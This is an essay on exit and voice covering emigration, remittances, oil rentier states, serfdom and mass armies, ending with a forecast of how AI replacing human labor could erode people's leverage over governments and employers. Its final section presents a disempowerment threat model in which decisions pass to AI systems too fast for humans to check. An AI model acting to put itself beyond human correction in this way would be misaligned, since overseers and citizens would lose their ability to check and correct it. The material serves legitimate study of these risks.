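Many of the European states that lost large numbers of people to emigration before the First World War also gave more of their citizens the vote. Hirschman suggested that the two might be connected, because with many of the discontented gone, rulers could safely let the rest take part in politics. Emigration would then have both reduced militant protest and increased voting. He wondered whether it had similarly helped Greece, Portugal and Spain become democracies in the 1970s, after many of their workers had moved to France and Germany.

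Hirschman had little evidence for this. He cited a study of Italy in the decade before the First World War, which found that socialists got fewer votes where more people had emigrated. Perhaps the socialists had left, but laborers with strong organizations may also have had less reason to leave. Rulers might also have extended the vote because they feared the people who remained. It would help to know whether places that lost more people for reasons unrelated to their politics then had a weaker or a stronger opposition.

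### Swedish emigrants and the labor movement

In *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2018) tried to determine whether emigration pushed Sweden to improve. About 1.3 million people, a quarter of the country's average population, left between 1860 and 1920. Simply comparing places that lost many people with places that lost few would not isolate the effect of emigration, because a harsh landlord might both drive laborers out and keep unions away.

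Karadja and Prawitz instead used the frosts that ruined harvests during the growing seasons of 1864 to 1867 and set off the first wave of emigration. Nearly all emigrants sailed from Gothenburg or Malmö, so people living near these ports could leave more cheaply. A bad frost therefore led to more emigration near a port than far from one. Early emigrants sent home letters and prepaid tickets, so the places that lost many people in the 1860s kept losing them for decades. Karadja and Prawitz measured the effect of the extra emigration caused by the combination of frost and a nearby port. They controlled separately for frost and for distance to a port, since either could have influenced politics in other ways.

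| Change in emigration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Doubled | Membership in unions and the Social Democratic Party 2.3 percentage points higher, 1900–1920 |
| 10 percent higher | Participation in the 1909 general strike 0.32 points higher |
| 10 percent higher | Left-wing vote 1.2 points higher and turnout 0.8 points higher, 1911–1921 |
| Doubled | Local welfare spending 1.1 kronor per person higher in 1919, or 40 percent of the average |

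The effect on membership is large because few Swedes belonged to a union or the party at the time. A rise of 2.3 points would move an average municipality to about the 90th percentile. The effect remained even when Karadja and Prawitz assumed that no emigrant would have joined, so the departure of non-members doesn't fully explain it.

They think the chance to emigrate made organizing less dangerous. Swedish employers could fire, evict and blacklist union members. Suppose a worker values membership at 10 and sees a one-in-four chance of being fired for it, which would leave him worse off by 60. His expected loss is 15, so he doesn't join. If a cousin in Chicago can find him work, being fired would leave him worse off by only 20. His expected loss falls to 5, so he joins.

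In 1906, the main employer in Ljusne, who owned every building in the town, fired leading Social Democrats after a dispute and used the local police to intimidate others. More than a hundred workers emigrated, and the newspaper coverage badly damaged the employer's reputation. Unions in Stockholm held English courses and helped their members leave.

Local elites seem to have made concessions as well. Municipalities with more emigration already spent more on welfare in 1918, when a rich resident could have up to 40 times as many votes as a poorer one. Landowners worried about losing labor, and others about losing conscripts. Members of parliament repeatedly proposed restricting emigration, but parliament never did, and in 1913 a public commission recommended improving conditions at home instead. So Hirschman was probably wrong, at least about Sweden, to think that emigration caused Europe's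 governments no visible trouble. The study doesn't directly test his idea about the vote, because suffrage was set nationally and Karadja and Prawitz compared municipalities. But if emigration had made reform safe by removing the opposition, the labor movement should have been weaker where more people had left.

Pettersson-Lidbom (2022) disputes the result in a comment on *Exit, Voice and Political Change*. He argues that the method fails to account for migration within Sweden and for other differences linked to frost and ports, and that errors in the emigration records distort the estimates. He also disputes the statistical tests. The frost readings came from only 32 weather stations, so many neighboring municipalities share a reading, and the roughly 2,400 municipalities provide far fewer than 2,400 independent comparisons.

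Karadja and Prawitz had answered an earlier version of this criticism in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"* (2020). They reported two tests in which errors in the records did not bias the result, and argued that Pettersson-Lidbom's additional controls removed most of the variation they needed. The historical record makes it plausible that emigration helped Swedish unions, but the exact figures in the table deserve less confidence.

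### Land reform in Mexico

Emigration seems to have had the opposite effect in Mexico. After the revolution of the 1910s, villages could petition the government for land from large estates. Petitioning was dangerous because landowners used violence against villagers and officials could punish them while they waited for a decision, according to *Seminar Summary* (Frim-Abrams, 2024), a report of a talk by the political scientist Emily Sellars. Many people could go to the United States instead, until the crash of 1929 largely ended that option.

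Sellars (2016) found that land reform lagged in high-emigration areas compared with low-emigration areas before the 1929 crash, and that the pattern reversed after 1930.

She explains this partly by what villagers expected of one another. Say a successful petition would bring each person who signs land worth 100, and the effort and danger of signing are as bad as losing 40. If the villagers think the petition has a 60 percent chance of succeeding, signing is worth 60 on average, so they sign. But if they suspect that the younger men will soon leave for Texas, they may put the chance at 30 percent. Signing is then worth only 30, and even villagers who could never leave stop petitioning. The government faces less pressure to hand over land, which gives people another reason to leave.

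The crash may have influenced reform in other ways. Many emigrants came home during the Depression, and they may have brought back new demands and added to the number of villagers who wanted land. Landowners in areas with high emigration may also have become poorer or politically weaker. Still, Sellars found that at other times in the twentieth century, mobilization and redistribution also rose when emigration became harder and fell when it became easier.

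When workers emigrated, an employer in Ljusne, Sweden, lost labor he needed, while a Mexican landowner lost some labor but also got rid of people who were claiming his land. According to a University of Oxford summary of Sellars's book, landed elites and officials often let workers leave because their departure weakened collective action.

The option to leave also affected activists differently in Sweden and Mexico. A Swedish worker could risk joining a union because he could emigrate if his employer fired him, whereas a Mexican villager who planned to leave anyway had little reason to spend years waiting for land.

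### Ideas sent home to Moldova

Moldovans began emigrating in large numbers after Russia's 1998 financial crisis damaged their economy. Some went to Russia and others to Italy and elsewhere in Western Europe. In *The Effect of Labor Migration on the Diffusion of Democracy* (2017), the economist Toman Barsbai and three co-authors used this split to study whether emigrants pass on political ideas.

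One study found that communities with more emigrants in the West gave fewer votes to the governing Communist Party, while emigration to Russia did not have this effect. Both groups of emigrants had left and sent money home, so absence and income alone can't easily explain the difference. The study accounted for how communities had voted before the migration began, but families who already favored the West may have been more likely to send someone there, and earlier votes may not fully reflect that preference.

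Even a modest effect could matter in Moldova. In April 2009 the Communists won 60 of the 101 seats in parliament, one fewer than they needed to choose the president. They lost their majority when the country voted again in July. Emigrants' relatives could act on what they had learned because the government held elections it could lose.

### What remittances pay for

Money from emigrants can help a government survive. In *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income* (2012), the political scientist Faisal Ahmed found that autocratic governments were less likely to fall when their countries received more foreign aid and remittances. To test whether the money was the cause, he looked at poor Muslim countries without oil. When oil prices rise, richer Gulf states give these countries more aid, and migrants working there send more money home. These increases have little to do with politics in the countries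 that receive the money.

Ahmed's explanation is that families use remittances to buy things the government would otherwise have to provide. Suppose a government spends $40 million on clinics and $60 million on its police and supporters. If families can pay private doctors with money from abroad, the government may be able to move $20 million from the clinics to the police without causing a riot.

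Abel Escribà-Folch, Covadonga Meseguer and Joseph Wright came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Remittances and Democratization* (2015). They found that remittances made democratic transitions more likely in dictatorships run by a dominant party. Such a party often keeps its voters with food parcels, jobs and other favors. A family that gets $100 a month from a daughter in Chicago can afford to lose a $20 parcel by voting for someone else. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says remittances helped in this way to end the long rule of Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party.

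*Remittances and Protest in Dictatorships* (2018), by the same three political scientists, found that remittances also increased protest. In surveys from eight African countries, people who received remittances protested more in areas that supported the opposition, but not in areas that supported the government.

The two sets of findings are compatible if remittances help whoever can make better use of them. A regime that relies on well-paid soldiers can gain when remittances let it spend less on clinics, while a party that buys poor people's votes has more to lose when those people become less poor. The emigrants' home region also matters, since money sent to a loyal region doesn't finance the opposition. Ahmed combined aid with remittances, and a government controls aid much more directly, so his results may overstate how much remittances alone help it.

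Remittances can also make a conflict harder to settle peacefully. *Emigrants and the onset of civil war* proposes that a government has trouble predicting how much money its opponents can raise from relatives abroad. It may therefore offer rebels too little, though it would have offered more if it had known their resources.

### Whom autocrats allow to leave

An autocrat deciding whether to open the border has to weigh these effects. Miller and Peters (2018), in *Restraining the Huddled Masses*, studied half a century of migration between pairs of countries. The number of people who leave depends partly on whether the government lets them, so Miller and Peters instead used geography and economic and social conditions to predict how many would leave and where they would go.

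Miller and Peters found that autocracies were more likely to become democratic, and restricted emigration more, when their emigrants would disproportionately go to democracies. Where they expected more people to leave for economic reasons, autocracies lasted longer and restricted emigration less. A ruler can benefit when critics leave and emigrants send money home, but those emigrants may also see democracy up close and tell their relatives about it. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* describes how East Germany managed this trade-off partly by choosing whom to let leave.

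Cuba has often opened its border when discontent was high, even though most emigrants went to the United States. In 1980, after about 10,000 people crowded into the Peruvian embassy in Havana, Fidel Castro let anyone leave from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 people left in six months. In August 1994, after a riot on Havana's seafront, he told the coast guard to stop turning back rafts, and more than 30,000 people left before the United States and Cuba reached an agreement. The Cato Institute argues that Mariel was a safety valve that arguably strengthened the regime. Castro could open the border when he wanted to be rid of people and then close it, so those who stayed gained little bargaining power.

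The most recent exodus was much bigger. In July 2021 thousands of Cubans joined the largest protests in decades, and the government arrested more than a thousand people. That November Nicaragua, a Cuban ally, dropped its visa requirement for Cubans, which gave them a route toward the United States. Cuba's official population fell from about 11.1 million at the end of 2021 to about 9.7 million at the end of 2024, mostly through emigration.

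Emigration from Cuba probably removed many potential protesters, but it also took away doctors, teachers and young workers. Cubans still protested over blackouts and food shortages in March 2024. The dollars emigrants send home partly offset the government's loss, because relatives spend some of the money in state-owned shops.

### Departures from Russia since 2022

Hundreds of thousands of Russians left after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and more followed when President Putin announced a partial mobilization that September. The Bell, an independent Russian news outlet, estimated in 2024 that at least 650,000 had not returned. The government mostly let people leave, even men it might have drafted, but later adopted a law barring anyone with a draft summons from leaving.

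The Russian government tried to keep people whose work it needed. In March 2022 it offered employees of technology companies cheap mortgages and deferments from military service, and that autumn it exempted many of them from mobilization. In terms of Clark and colleagues' game, the government made these offers because it depended on its programmers and they could credibly leave. It did not offer to end the war or let people criticize it.

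The emigrants were much better educated and more politically active than the average Russian, according to surveys by OutRush, a research project that the political scientists Emil Kamalov and Ivetta Sergeeva began in 2022. That fits the safety-valve prediction, but it doesn't show that they would have protested if they had stayed. The monitoring group OVD-Info counted nearly 20,000 detentions at antiwar protests in 2022, and a law passed that March made spreading "false information" about the army punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Given this repression, protest would probably have shrunk even if the border had been closed.

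Russian emigrants have kept using voice from abroad, through independent news channels and demonstrations. In March 2024, thousands queued at Russian embassies at noon on the last day of the presidential election to show their opposition. Officially, Putin won 87 percent of the vote. There is little evidence about how the departures have affected Russia itself, partly because researchers lack reliable local figures on emigration and can't trust the election results. This makes it hard to compare areas within Russia, as others have done with Swedish municipalities and East German counties.

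### When departures create pressure

Emigration is most likely to push a country to improve if those in charge lose something they can't easily replace. Swedish employers needed workers, and Irish politicians feared that the nation was dying. The people who stay must also be able to use their bargaining power, through a union that survives the departures or an election that can remove the government. Finally, people must still be able to leave. A prepaid ticket to Minnesota was useful to a Swedish worker because he could use it the following year if his employer broke a promise.

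Emigration is more likely to act as a safety valve, relieving pressure on the government to improve, if the people most likely to organize leave for good and the government can do without them. This is especially likely when the ruler decides who leaves and when, as in Cuba. Remittances strengthen the effect if the government can collect part of the money or cut services that families then pay for themselves. Ideas from abroad work against the effect if emigrants live in freer countries and their relatives have some way to act on what they hear.

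Even where departures increase voice, those who remain may want something the emigrants would have opposed. In *Emigration and radical right populism* (2025), Dancygier and colleagues found that populist radical-right parties did better in European regions that were losing people. They also followed Swedish voting precincts over time and found that departures raised these parties' vote share, mainly at the expense of the Social Democrats, whom emigration had apparently helped a century earlier. Departures changed both who was left to vote and the views of those who stayed. They had real grievances about the decline around them, which the established parties had not addressed effectively.

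## What happens where rulers do not need their people's consent or taxes?

Around 1910 Mubarak, the ruler of Kuwait, raised taxes on the pearl trade to pay for his desert wars. Several of the richest merchants sailed to Bahrain with their boats and crews. Mubarak depended on the merchants for revenue, so he withdrew the taxes and asked them to come home. According to Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), the merchants lost this power after Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946. The ruler now got far more from foreign oil companies than pearls had ever brought in, so he would hardly have missed the merchants if they had left again. He made them much richer by giving them contracts and buying their land at generous prices, and in return they mostly kept out of politics.

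Political scientists have examined whether something similar happened in other countries that depend on oil. Historians have studied the reverse case, in which landlords badly needed people's labor but still gave them very little for it.

### How oil money can replace consent

Kuwait is a rentier state, meaning that its government relies on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing its people's work. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce and sells for $70, economists call the $60 difference a rent. Most of this rent comes from foreign buyers and goes straight to the government, and only a small part of the population does the work that earns it.

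*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) collects several explanations of how oil revenue could keep a ruler in power. Kings in early modern England and France had to listen to parliaments because they wanted to raise taxes, and a government that hardly taxes anyone faces fewer demands for representation. It can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, and use its money to keep businesses and associations from becoming independent of the state. If people still protest, it can afford more soldiers and police. In the formal game of Clark and colleagues, oil money would reduce what the government loses when a citizen leaves and make it harder for citizens to use voice.

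Ross quotes one doubter of the tax argument, the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but hardly any pressure for democracy. The best evidence for the argument comes from an experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Jonathan Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), studied a city where most residents had never paid a formal tax and the government sent property-tax collectors to randomly chosen neighborhoods. In those neighborhoods, about 5 percentage points more people came to a public meeting with officials or handed in an evaluation of the government than in the untaxed ones, an increase of almost a third. Taxes can evidently make people speak up, though the experiment didn't test whether officials gave them what they asked for.

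A rentier state still needs the few people who produce its income. In the autumn of 1978, Iran's oil workers went on strike against the Shah, and the country's output fell from nearly six million barrels a day to a small fraction of that. The Shah had spent much of his oil money on one of the biggest armies in the region, but soldiers couldn't run the wells, and he left the country in January 1979. Venezuela's oil workers went on strike against President Hugo Chávez in December 2002. He fired about 18,000 of them, got enough oil flowing again with the rest, and stayed in office until he died.

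Rulers can need things other than money from their people. Kuwait got an elected parliament in 1963, two years after Iraq had claimed the country. The emir suspended parliament in 1986 and restored it in 1992, after an Iraqi occupation during which he had needed Kuwaitis' support. In May 2024 a later emir suspended it again for up to four years.

### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a scale on which 0 is a complete autocracy and 10 a full democracy. He tested whether a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, helped predict its score five years later. He accounted for its earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower than the model would otherwise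 predict. The effect was smaller but still present when he allowed for the Arabian Peninsula being different. Exports of food and other farm products showed no such effect. This fits the rentier argument, because farming employs many people and its earnings seldom go straight to the state.

Oil did more damage to democracy in poor countries. Ross imagines a country of 20 million people that finds a field worth $10 billion a year. If the average income is $800, the model predicts that the country's democracy score will fall by 0.93 points within five years, even after allowing for the way higher income promotes democracy. If the average income is $8,000, the predicted fall is only 0.16 points.

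Ross was less able to show why this happens. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes did become more democratic, but adding these taxes to the model reduced the effect of oil by only 17 percent, and adding military spending reduced it by 6 percent. He also reports in a footnote that the effect is no longer statistically significant when he compares each country only with itself over time.

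A country with weak institutions may stay a dictatorship and also depend on oil because little else in its economy works. Comparing it with Denmark would then make oil appear to cause dictatorship. To address this problem, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data reaching back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on resources. Of 53 resource-reliant countries, eight showed signs of a resource curse, 19 showed the opposite, and 26 had no clear pattern. In statistical models covering up to 163 countries, they found no harm to democracy from oil, and some models suggested a benefit.

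In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and accepted this result for most of the period. But no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also kept much of the profit. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. If oil protects rulers by giving them money, it should have protected them mainly after governments took over the profits.

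| Chance that a country becomes democratic in a given year | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil income below $100 per person | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Oil income above $100 per person | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Oil income above $500 per person | 1.90% | 0.74% |

A dictatorship with a 3.70 percent chance of becoming democratic each year has a 56 percent chance of doing so at some point in 22 years. At 1.56 percent a year, the chance is 29 percent. Haber and Menaldo missed the effect because they looked at oil countries one by one. Many of these countries did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but the rest of the world changed much more.

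Andersen and Ross found the same break when they compared each country with its own past and accounted for how democratic its region was. The size of the effect is less certain. An extra $2,600 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years if the break is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. They acknowledge they can't prove nationalization was the cause. Oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s, and the comparison depends heavily on a single wave of democratization that spread through Latin America and eastern Europe but largely missed the Gulf.

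Later research has mostly supported the claim that oil helps dictatorships last. In *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* (2019), Traviss Cassidy used the location of sedimentary basins, where oil can form, to predict which countries would produce it. Geology has little to do with how well a government works, so this method addresses much of Haber and Menaldo's objection. Cassidy still found that oil impedes democracy. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross says there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable, but he no longer makes the same claim for other minerals.

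Latin America is the main exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that dictatorships there were more likely to democratize if they had oil. He argues that the rich fear elections less when the government can pay for schools and pensions with oil revenue instead of taxing the rich. So oil can make a ruler less dependent on the public, but it can also make an elite less determined to keep the public out of power. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how unequal the country is and who opposes democracy there.

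### Norway

Norway comes between Syria and Iran in Ross's ranking of countries by their reliance on oil exports, but it has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had governed itself under a constitution since 1814, and all adults could vote by 1913, decades before oil companies found the first big field in the North Sea in 1969.

Norwegian politicians could have spent the country's oil revenue to stay in office, but rivals could expose them and voters could remove them. Parliament set up a fund for the revenue in 1990. Since 2001, governments have followed a guideline that limits what they spend from it, on average, to its expected return, now put at 3 percent a year. The fund is worth about $2 trillion, and anyone can look up what it owns. Norwegians can therefore see how much money there is and argue about it at elections, which people in most oil dictatorships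 can't do.

Botswana became independent in 1966 with an elected parliament, a year before prospectors found its first big diamond deposit. One party governed for 58 years, but it left office peacefully after losing the election of October 2024, when diamond sales had slumped. Venezuelans had elected their presidents for forty years when Chávez took office in 1999, yet he and his successor dismantled the democracy. But Venezuela exported oil long before it became a democracy, so it is not much evidence about institutions that predate resource wealth.

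Norway is good evidence that strong institutions can survive a large oil income that few people work to produce, but its government has always depended heavily on its people. Norwegians pay income tax and a 25 percent sales tax, and money from the country's oil fund covers only about a quarter of the state budget. Kuwait, by contrast, has no personal income tax. A Norwegian government that drove away its nurses and engineers would lose taxes as well as votes, so we can't learn from Norway how long elections would last if a government could live on the fund alone.

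### Scarce workers and open land

Rulers may treat people badly even when they need them, and the history of farm labor gives many examples. In *Slavery as an Industrial System* (1900), the Dutch ethnologist H. J. Nieboer argued that employers turn to slavery where land is plentiful, because nobody has to work for someone else when anyone can clear a field and live off it. Where all the land has an owner, hunger makes people look for an employer, so employers don't need to enslave them.

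The economist Evsey Domar sharpened the argument in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). He wrote that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, although any two can. Suppose a peasant can grow ten sacks of grain on either empty land or the lord's land. He won't work for the lord for less than ten sacks, which leaves the lord nothing. To keep four sacks for himself, the lord has to stop the peasant from leaving. The northern United States had free land and free farmers but few idle landlords, while the South had free land and landlords who used slaves.

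Domar's main case was Russia. In the sixteenth century, conquests to the south and east opened up new land, and peasants began leaving the old estates for it. The tsar paid his cavalry officers with estates, which were worth little without peasants to work them. Because the officers needed this labor, the government gradually restricted the peasants' right to leave, and from 1649 landlords could reclaim runaways no matter how long ago they had fled.

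Hirschman noticed that Nieboer wrote at about the same time as Frederick Jackson Turner, the historian who credited America's open frontier with producing its democracy. Open land makes leaving attractive, but it makes people free only if nobody can stop them from going. Domar's theory doesn't explain when a government will help landlords catch runaways, which he treated as a political question.

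### After the Black Death

The plague of 1347 to 1352 killed at least a third of Europe's people, which made labor scarce. English landlords reacted much as Domar would expect. A law of 1351 ordered laborers to work for what they had earned before the plague and punished those who left an employer before their term was up. But landlords also wanted one another's workers, and many took in runaways without asking questions, while towns took in others. Wages rose despite the law, and serfdom had almost disappeared from England by about 1500.

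East of the river Elbe, landlords tightened their hold on the peasants. In Poland, a law of 1496 let only one peasant a year leave each village. Towns were fewer and weaker than in the west, and nobles had more control over the courts. The historian Robert Brenner also stressed that western villages had longer experience of organizing against their lords, so western peasants had more voice as well as better places to go.

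The plague allows only a rough comparison between western and eastern Europe, though it is often described as one shock with two outcomes. Eastern serfdom hardened more than a century later, when landlords were exporting grain to western cities. Recent studies of ancient pollen also suggest that farming in parts of Poland continued without a break, so the plague may have killed far fewer people there.

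Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky showed in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) how a scarcity of labor can lead to either more coercion or less. In their model, an employer pays a worker a reward if the work succeeds. He can also spend money on force, which makes refusing the job worse for her, so she accepts a smaller reward. Force saves him the most when she works hard, because he then has to pay the reward more often. A worker with a good alternative is expensive to motivate, so the employer asks her for less effort and gains less from force.

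In the model, a scarcity of workers makes force more profitable by raising the price of what each remaining worker produces, but it may also make force less profitable by giving workers better places to go. In the simplest version, the amount of force depends on the gap between the value of a worker's output and the value of her alternatives.

| | Value of a worker's output | Value of leaving | Gap | Use of force |
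|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 100 | 40 | 60 | |
| Afterward, where towns and other lords take runaways | 130 | 90 | 40 | Falls |
| Afterward, where runaways have few places to go | 130 | 50 | 80 | Rises |

The lord needs the worker equally in the last two rows, and the worker does better in the first of them only because she can leave. The grain trade also fits the model, because foreign demand raised the value of Polish peasants' work without giving them anywhere new to go.

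Two later studies support the idea that when people cannot leave, a greater need for their labor leads to more coercion. In *Was Domar Right?* (2017), Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie examined data for 1757 on more than 11,000 serf villages in Bohemia and found that landlords demanded more forced labor where workers were scarcer relative to land. In *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013), Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman studied industrial Britain, where until 1875 a court could jail a worker for quitting before a contract ended. They found that employers prosecuted more workers when demand for coal, iron or textiles rose. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in the counties that had prosecuted the most. British employers needed their workers just as much before 1875 but could have them arrested for leaving, while Swedish employers in the same period risked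 losing workers to emigration to America.

### Mass armies and the vote

Governments have also needed people as soldiers. Swedish campaigners for wider voting rights demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle". In Britain, about four in ten men couldn't vote when the First World War began. In 1918, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, and lowered the age to 19 for men who had served in the war.

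The connection might run the other way if people fight more willingly for a state in which they have a say. Many historians date the mass army to the French Revolution, which called up citizens in 1793 to defend the republic. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage tested this in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), with data on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found little sign that the revolution changed the share of the population that states put under arms. Railways mattered much more, because they could move and feed huge armies. In the late twentieth century, armies shrank because missiles and guided bombs had made huge forces less useful.

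So governments came to need millions of soldiers largely for technical reasons, which makes it more plausible that this need led to political concessions. But the study explains only the size of armies and doesn't explain who got to vote. Prussia drafted young men throughout the nineteenth century, but until 1918 it weighted their votes by how much tax they paid. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most of those in the South couldn't vote until 1965. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, though it didn't need them as soldiers.

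The evidence is stronger for taxes. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Scheve and Stasavage tracked inheritance taxes in several countries from 1816 to 2000. Countries that mobilized for mass warfare raised their top rates sharply, while extending the vote had little effect by itself. Scheve and Stasavage think people accepted that a state conscripting the sons of the poor should also take wealth from the rich.

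Like serfs, conscripts can't lawfully leave, yet they have sometimes forced their commanders to give way. In the spring of 1917, after a disastrous offensive, soldiers in about half of France's divisions refused to attack, though most kept defending their trenches. The new commander, Philippe Pétain, had a few dozen men shot, but he also stopped the big offensives, improved the food and gave the men more leave. An army can punish a deserter, but it can't shoot half its divisions while facing the enemy. The men couldn't leave individually, but together they could withhold the service the army most needed. Serfs could seldom do this because they were scattered over thousands of estates and had fewer weapons.

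Most Western countries have since ended or shrunk the draft, and none took the vote away from the men they no longer needed as soldiers. But taxes on the rich fell, with the top American income tax rate dropping from 91 percent in the 1950s to 37 percent now. Scheve and Stasavage suggest that the case for high rates weakened as the wars that demanded mass sacrifice became more distant. Capital also became easier to move abroad, which would have pushed rates down anyway.

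The evidence is fairly strong that a dictator with oil money can keep refusing people a say, but much weaker that people who already have a say lose it when their rulers need them less. Kuwait's merchants did lose theirs, but they had only ever had informal influence over one man. Voters in Norway, and in countries that ended the draft, could still punish a government through elections, and they also kept working and paying taxes. No elected government has yet stopped needing its people as soldiers, workers and taxpayers all at once, so it is unknown how well elections would protect people's say if that happened.

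## What happens to exit and voice if AI replaces most human labor?

Oil and guided missiles each made some rulers less dependent on their people, but most people still had work that somebody needed. AI that could do nearly every job would let governments and employers do without people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers at once. AI has taken over some tasks, but it has not replaced human labor in general in any country, so claims about what would happen if it did are forecasts.

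### The argument from dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence governments and markets both deliberately, when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and without trying, because a state that needs educated and willing people has a reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. They expect both kinds to weaken as AI takes over people's work.

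Exit and voice could weaken without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI can do more cheaply loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Each replacement can look sensible by itself. Eventually the state gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, so it has less to gain from good schools or from giving people a say.

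In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI income with oil income. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. A state with oil income depends much less on its people for money. They expect AI to be worse, because an oil state still needs people to run its wells and ministries, and because oil runs out, which gives even a dictator some reason to develop other industries.

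The evidence from oil states supports this better for dictatorships than for established democracies, and even oil dictatorships differ greatly in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich rulers share their income when they fear a revolt. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that rulers can withdraw such concessions later, and that AI surveillance and armed drones may leave them with little to fear.

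The two works disagree somewhat about who would end up in charge. Drago and Laine mostly worry about the few people who control AI. Kulveit and colleagues think these people could also lose control as they hand over decisions to systems that work too fast for anyone to check. In that case, a citizen with a complaint might find nobody who understood the decision well enough to change it.

### What strikes, resignations and emigration would lose

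In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, although the law forbade federal employees to strike. President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept well over half of the flights going, and the strike failed. The government could not replace all the lost work, but it could replace enough to hold out for the years it took to train new controllers.

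AI could let many more employers keep operating without their workers. Hollywood's writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI, when AI was still a poor substitute for them. If the studios could have used AI to keep producing usable scripts, the writers would probably have won less.

Resigning would hurt the employer less for the same reason, and it would also leave the worker worse off than it does now. A programmer can credibly threaten to leave if other companies want programmers. Drago and Laine mention the free meals and laundry that technology companies have offered to keep them. But if every company can buy software that does her job, she loses her alternatives just as her employer stops needing her. In the game of Clark and colleagues, E and L would both fall. People also exit on moral grounds, by refusing to work for a company they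 consider harmful, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that such a company could use AI workers instead.

Refusing to pay taxes works only if the government needs the money. In 1990 millions of people in Britain didn't pay a new flat-rate local tax, and the following March the government announced that it would abolish the tax. Most rich countries still depend on taxes that many people pay. Taxes on companies made up only 11.5 percent of the average OECD member's revenue in 2022, according to Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse*, while Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether AI companies come to provide a share similar to oil's in those countries. If they did, a tax strike by a million households might do little damage, while a single company could do a great deal by moving its data centers abroad.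 The government would depend on those companies much as Sheikh Mubarak of Kuwait depended on his pearl merchants.

Swedish landowners and East German planners feared emigration because they were losing workers they couldn't replace, and AI would remove much of that fear. Ireland's politicians in the 1950s worried partly for the nation itself, a fear AI would not remove. A ruler with no use for people's work would have less reason to hold them by force, as East Germany and Russia's landlords did. But those who left would need somewhere to go, and many countries now admit migrants because they want workers.

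### Partial replacement can be enough

In Clark and colleagues' tax game, a government that has raised a citizen's tax can either collect a low tax every year or collect the high tax once, after which she takes her money elsewhere. The game assumes that the government loses everything she produced when she leaves. Suppose instead that the government can use AI to replace a share s of that output, and that it taxes the replacement at the high rate. This extension is only an illustration and comes from neither Clark and colleagues nor the writers on AI.

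If the government gives in, it collects τL × Y every year. If it ignores her, it collects τH × Y this year and s × τH × Y in every later year. With a discount factor of δ, these two streams are worth τL × Y ÷ (1 − δ) and τH × Y + δ × s × τH × Y ÷ (1 − δ). Y cancels out again, so the government responds only if

τL > (1 − δ) × τH + δ × s × τH

The table shows a citizen who earns $100,000 a year and whose tax rate has risen from 20 to 50 percent. The government's δ is 0.9, and she would leave if it ignored her.

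| Share of her output that AI replaces | Value of giving in | Value of ignoring her | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $50,000 | Gives in |
| One fifth | $200,000 | $140,000 | Gives in |
| One third | $200,000 | $200,000 | Has no reason to give in |
| One half | $200,000 | $275,000 | Ignores her |
| All | $200,000 | $500,000 | Ignores her |

Her threat therefore fails once AI can replace a third of what she produces. At that point the government gets about $16,700 in each later year instead of $20,000, and the extra $30,000 it took in the first year exactly offsets the loss. In the original game a patient government treated her better, but the government's patience helps her less here. Even a government that valued next year's dollar as much as this year's would ignore her if s were above 0.4.

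Her threat to leave is more effective against a smaller tax increase. If the government had raised the rate only from 20 to 25 percent and she would still leave over that, her threat would work until AI could replace about 78 percent of her output.

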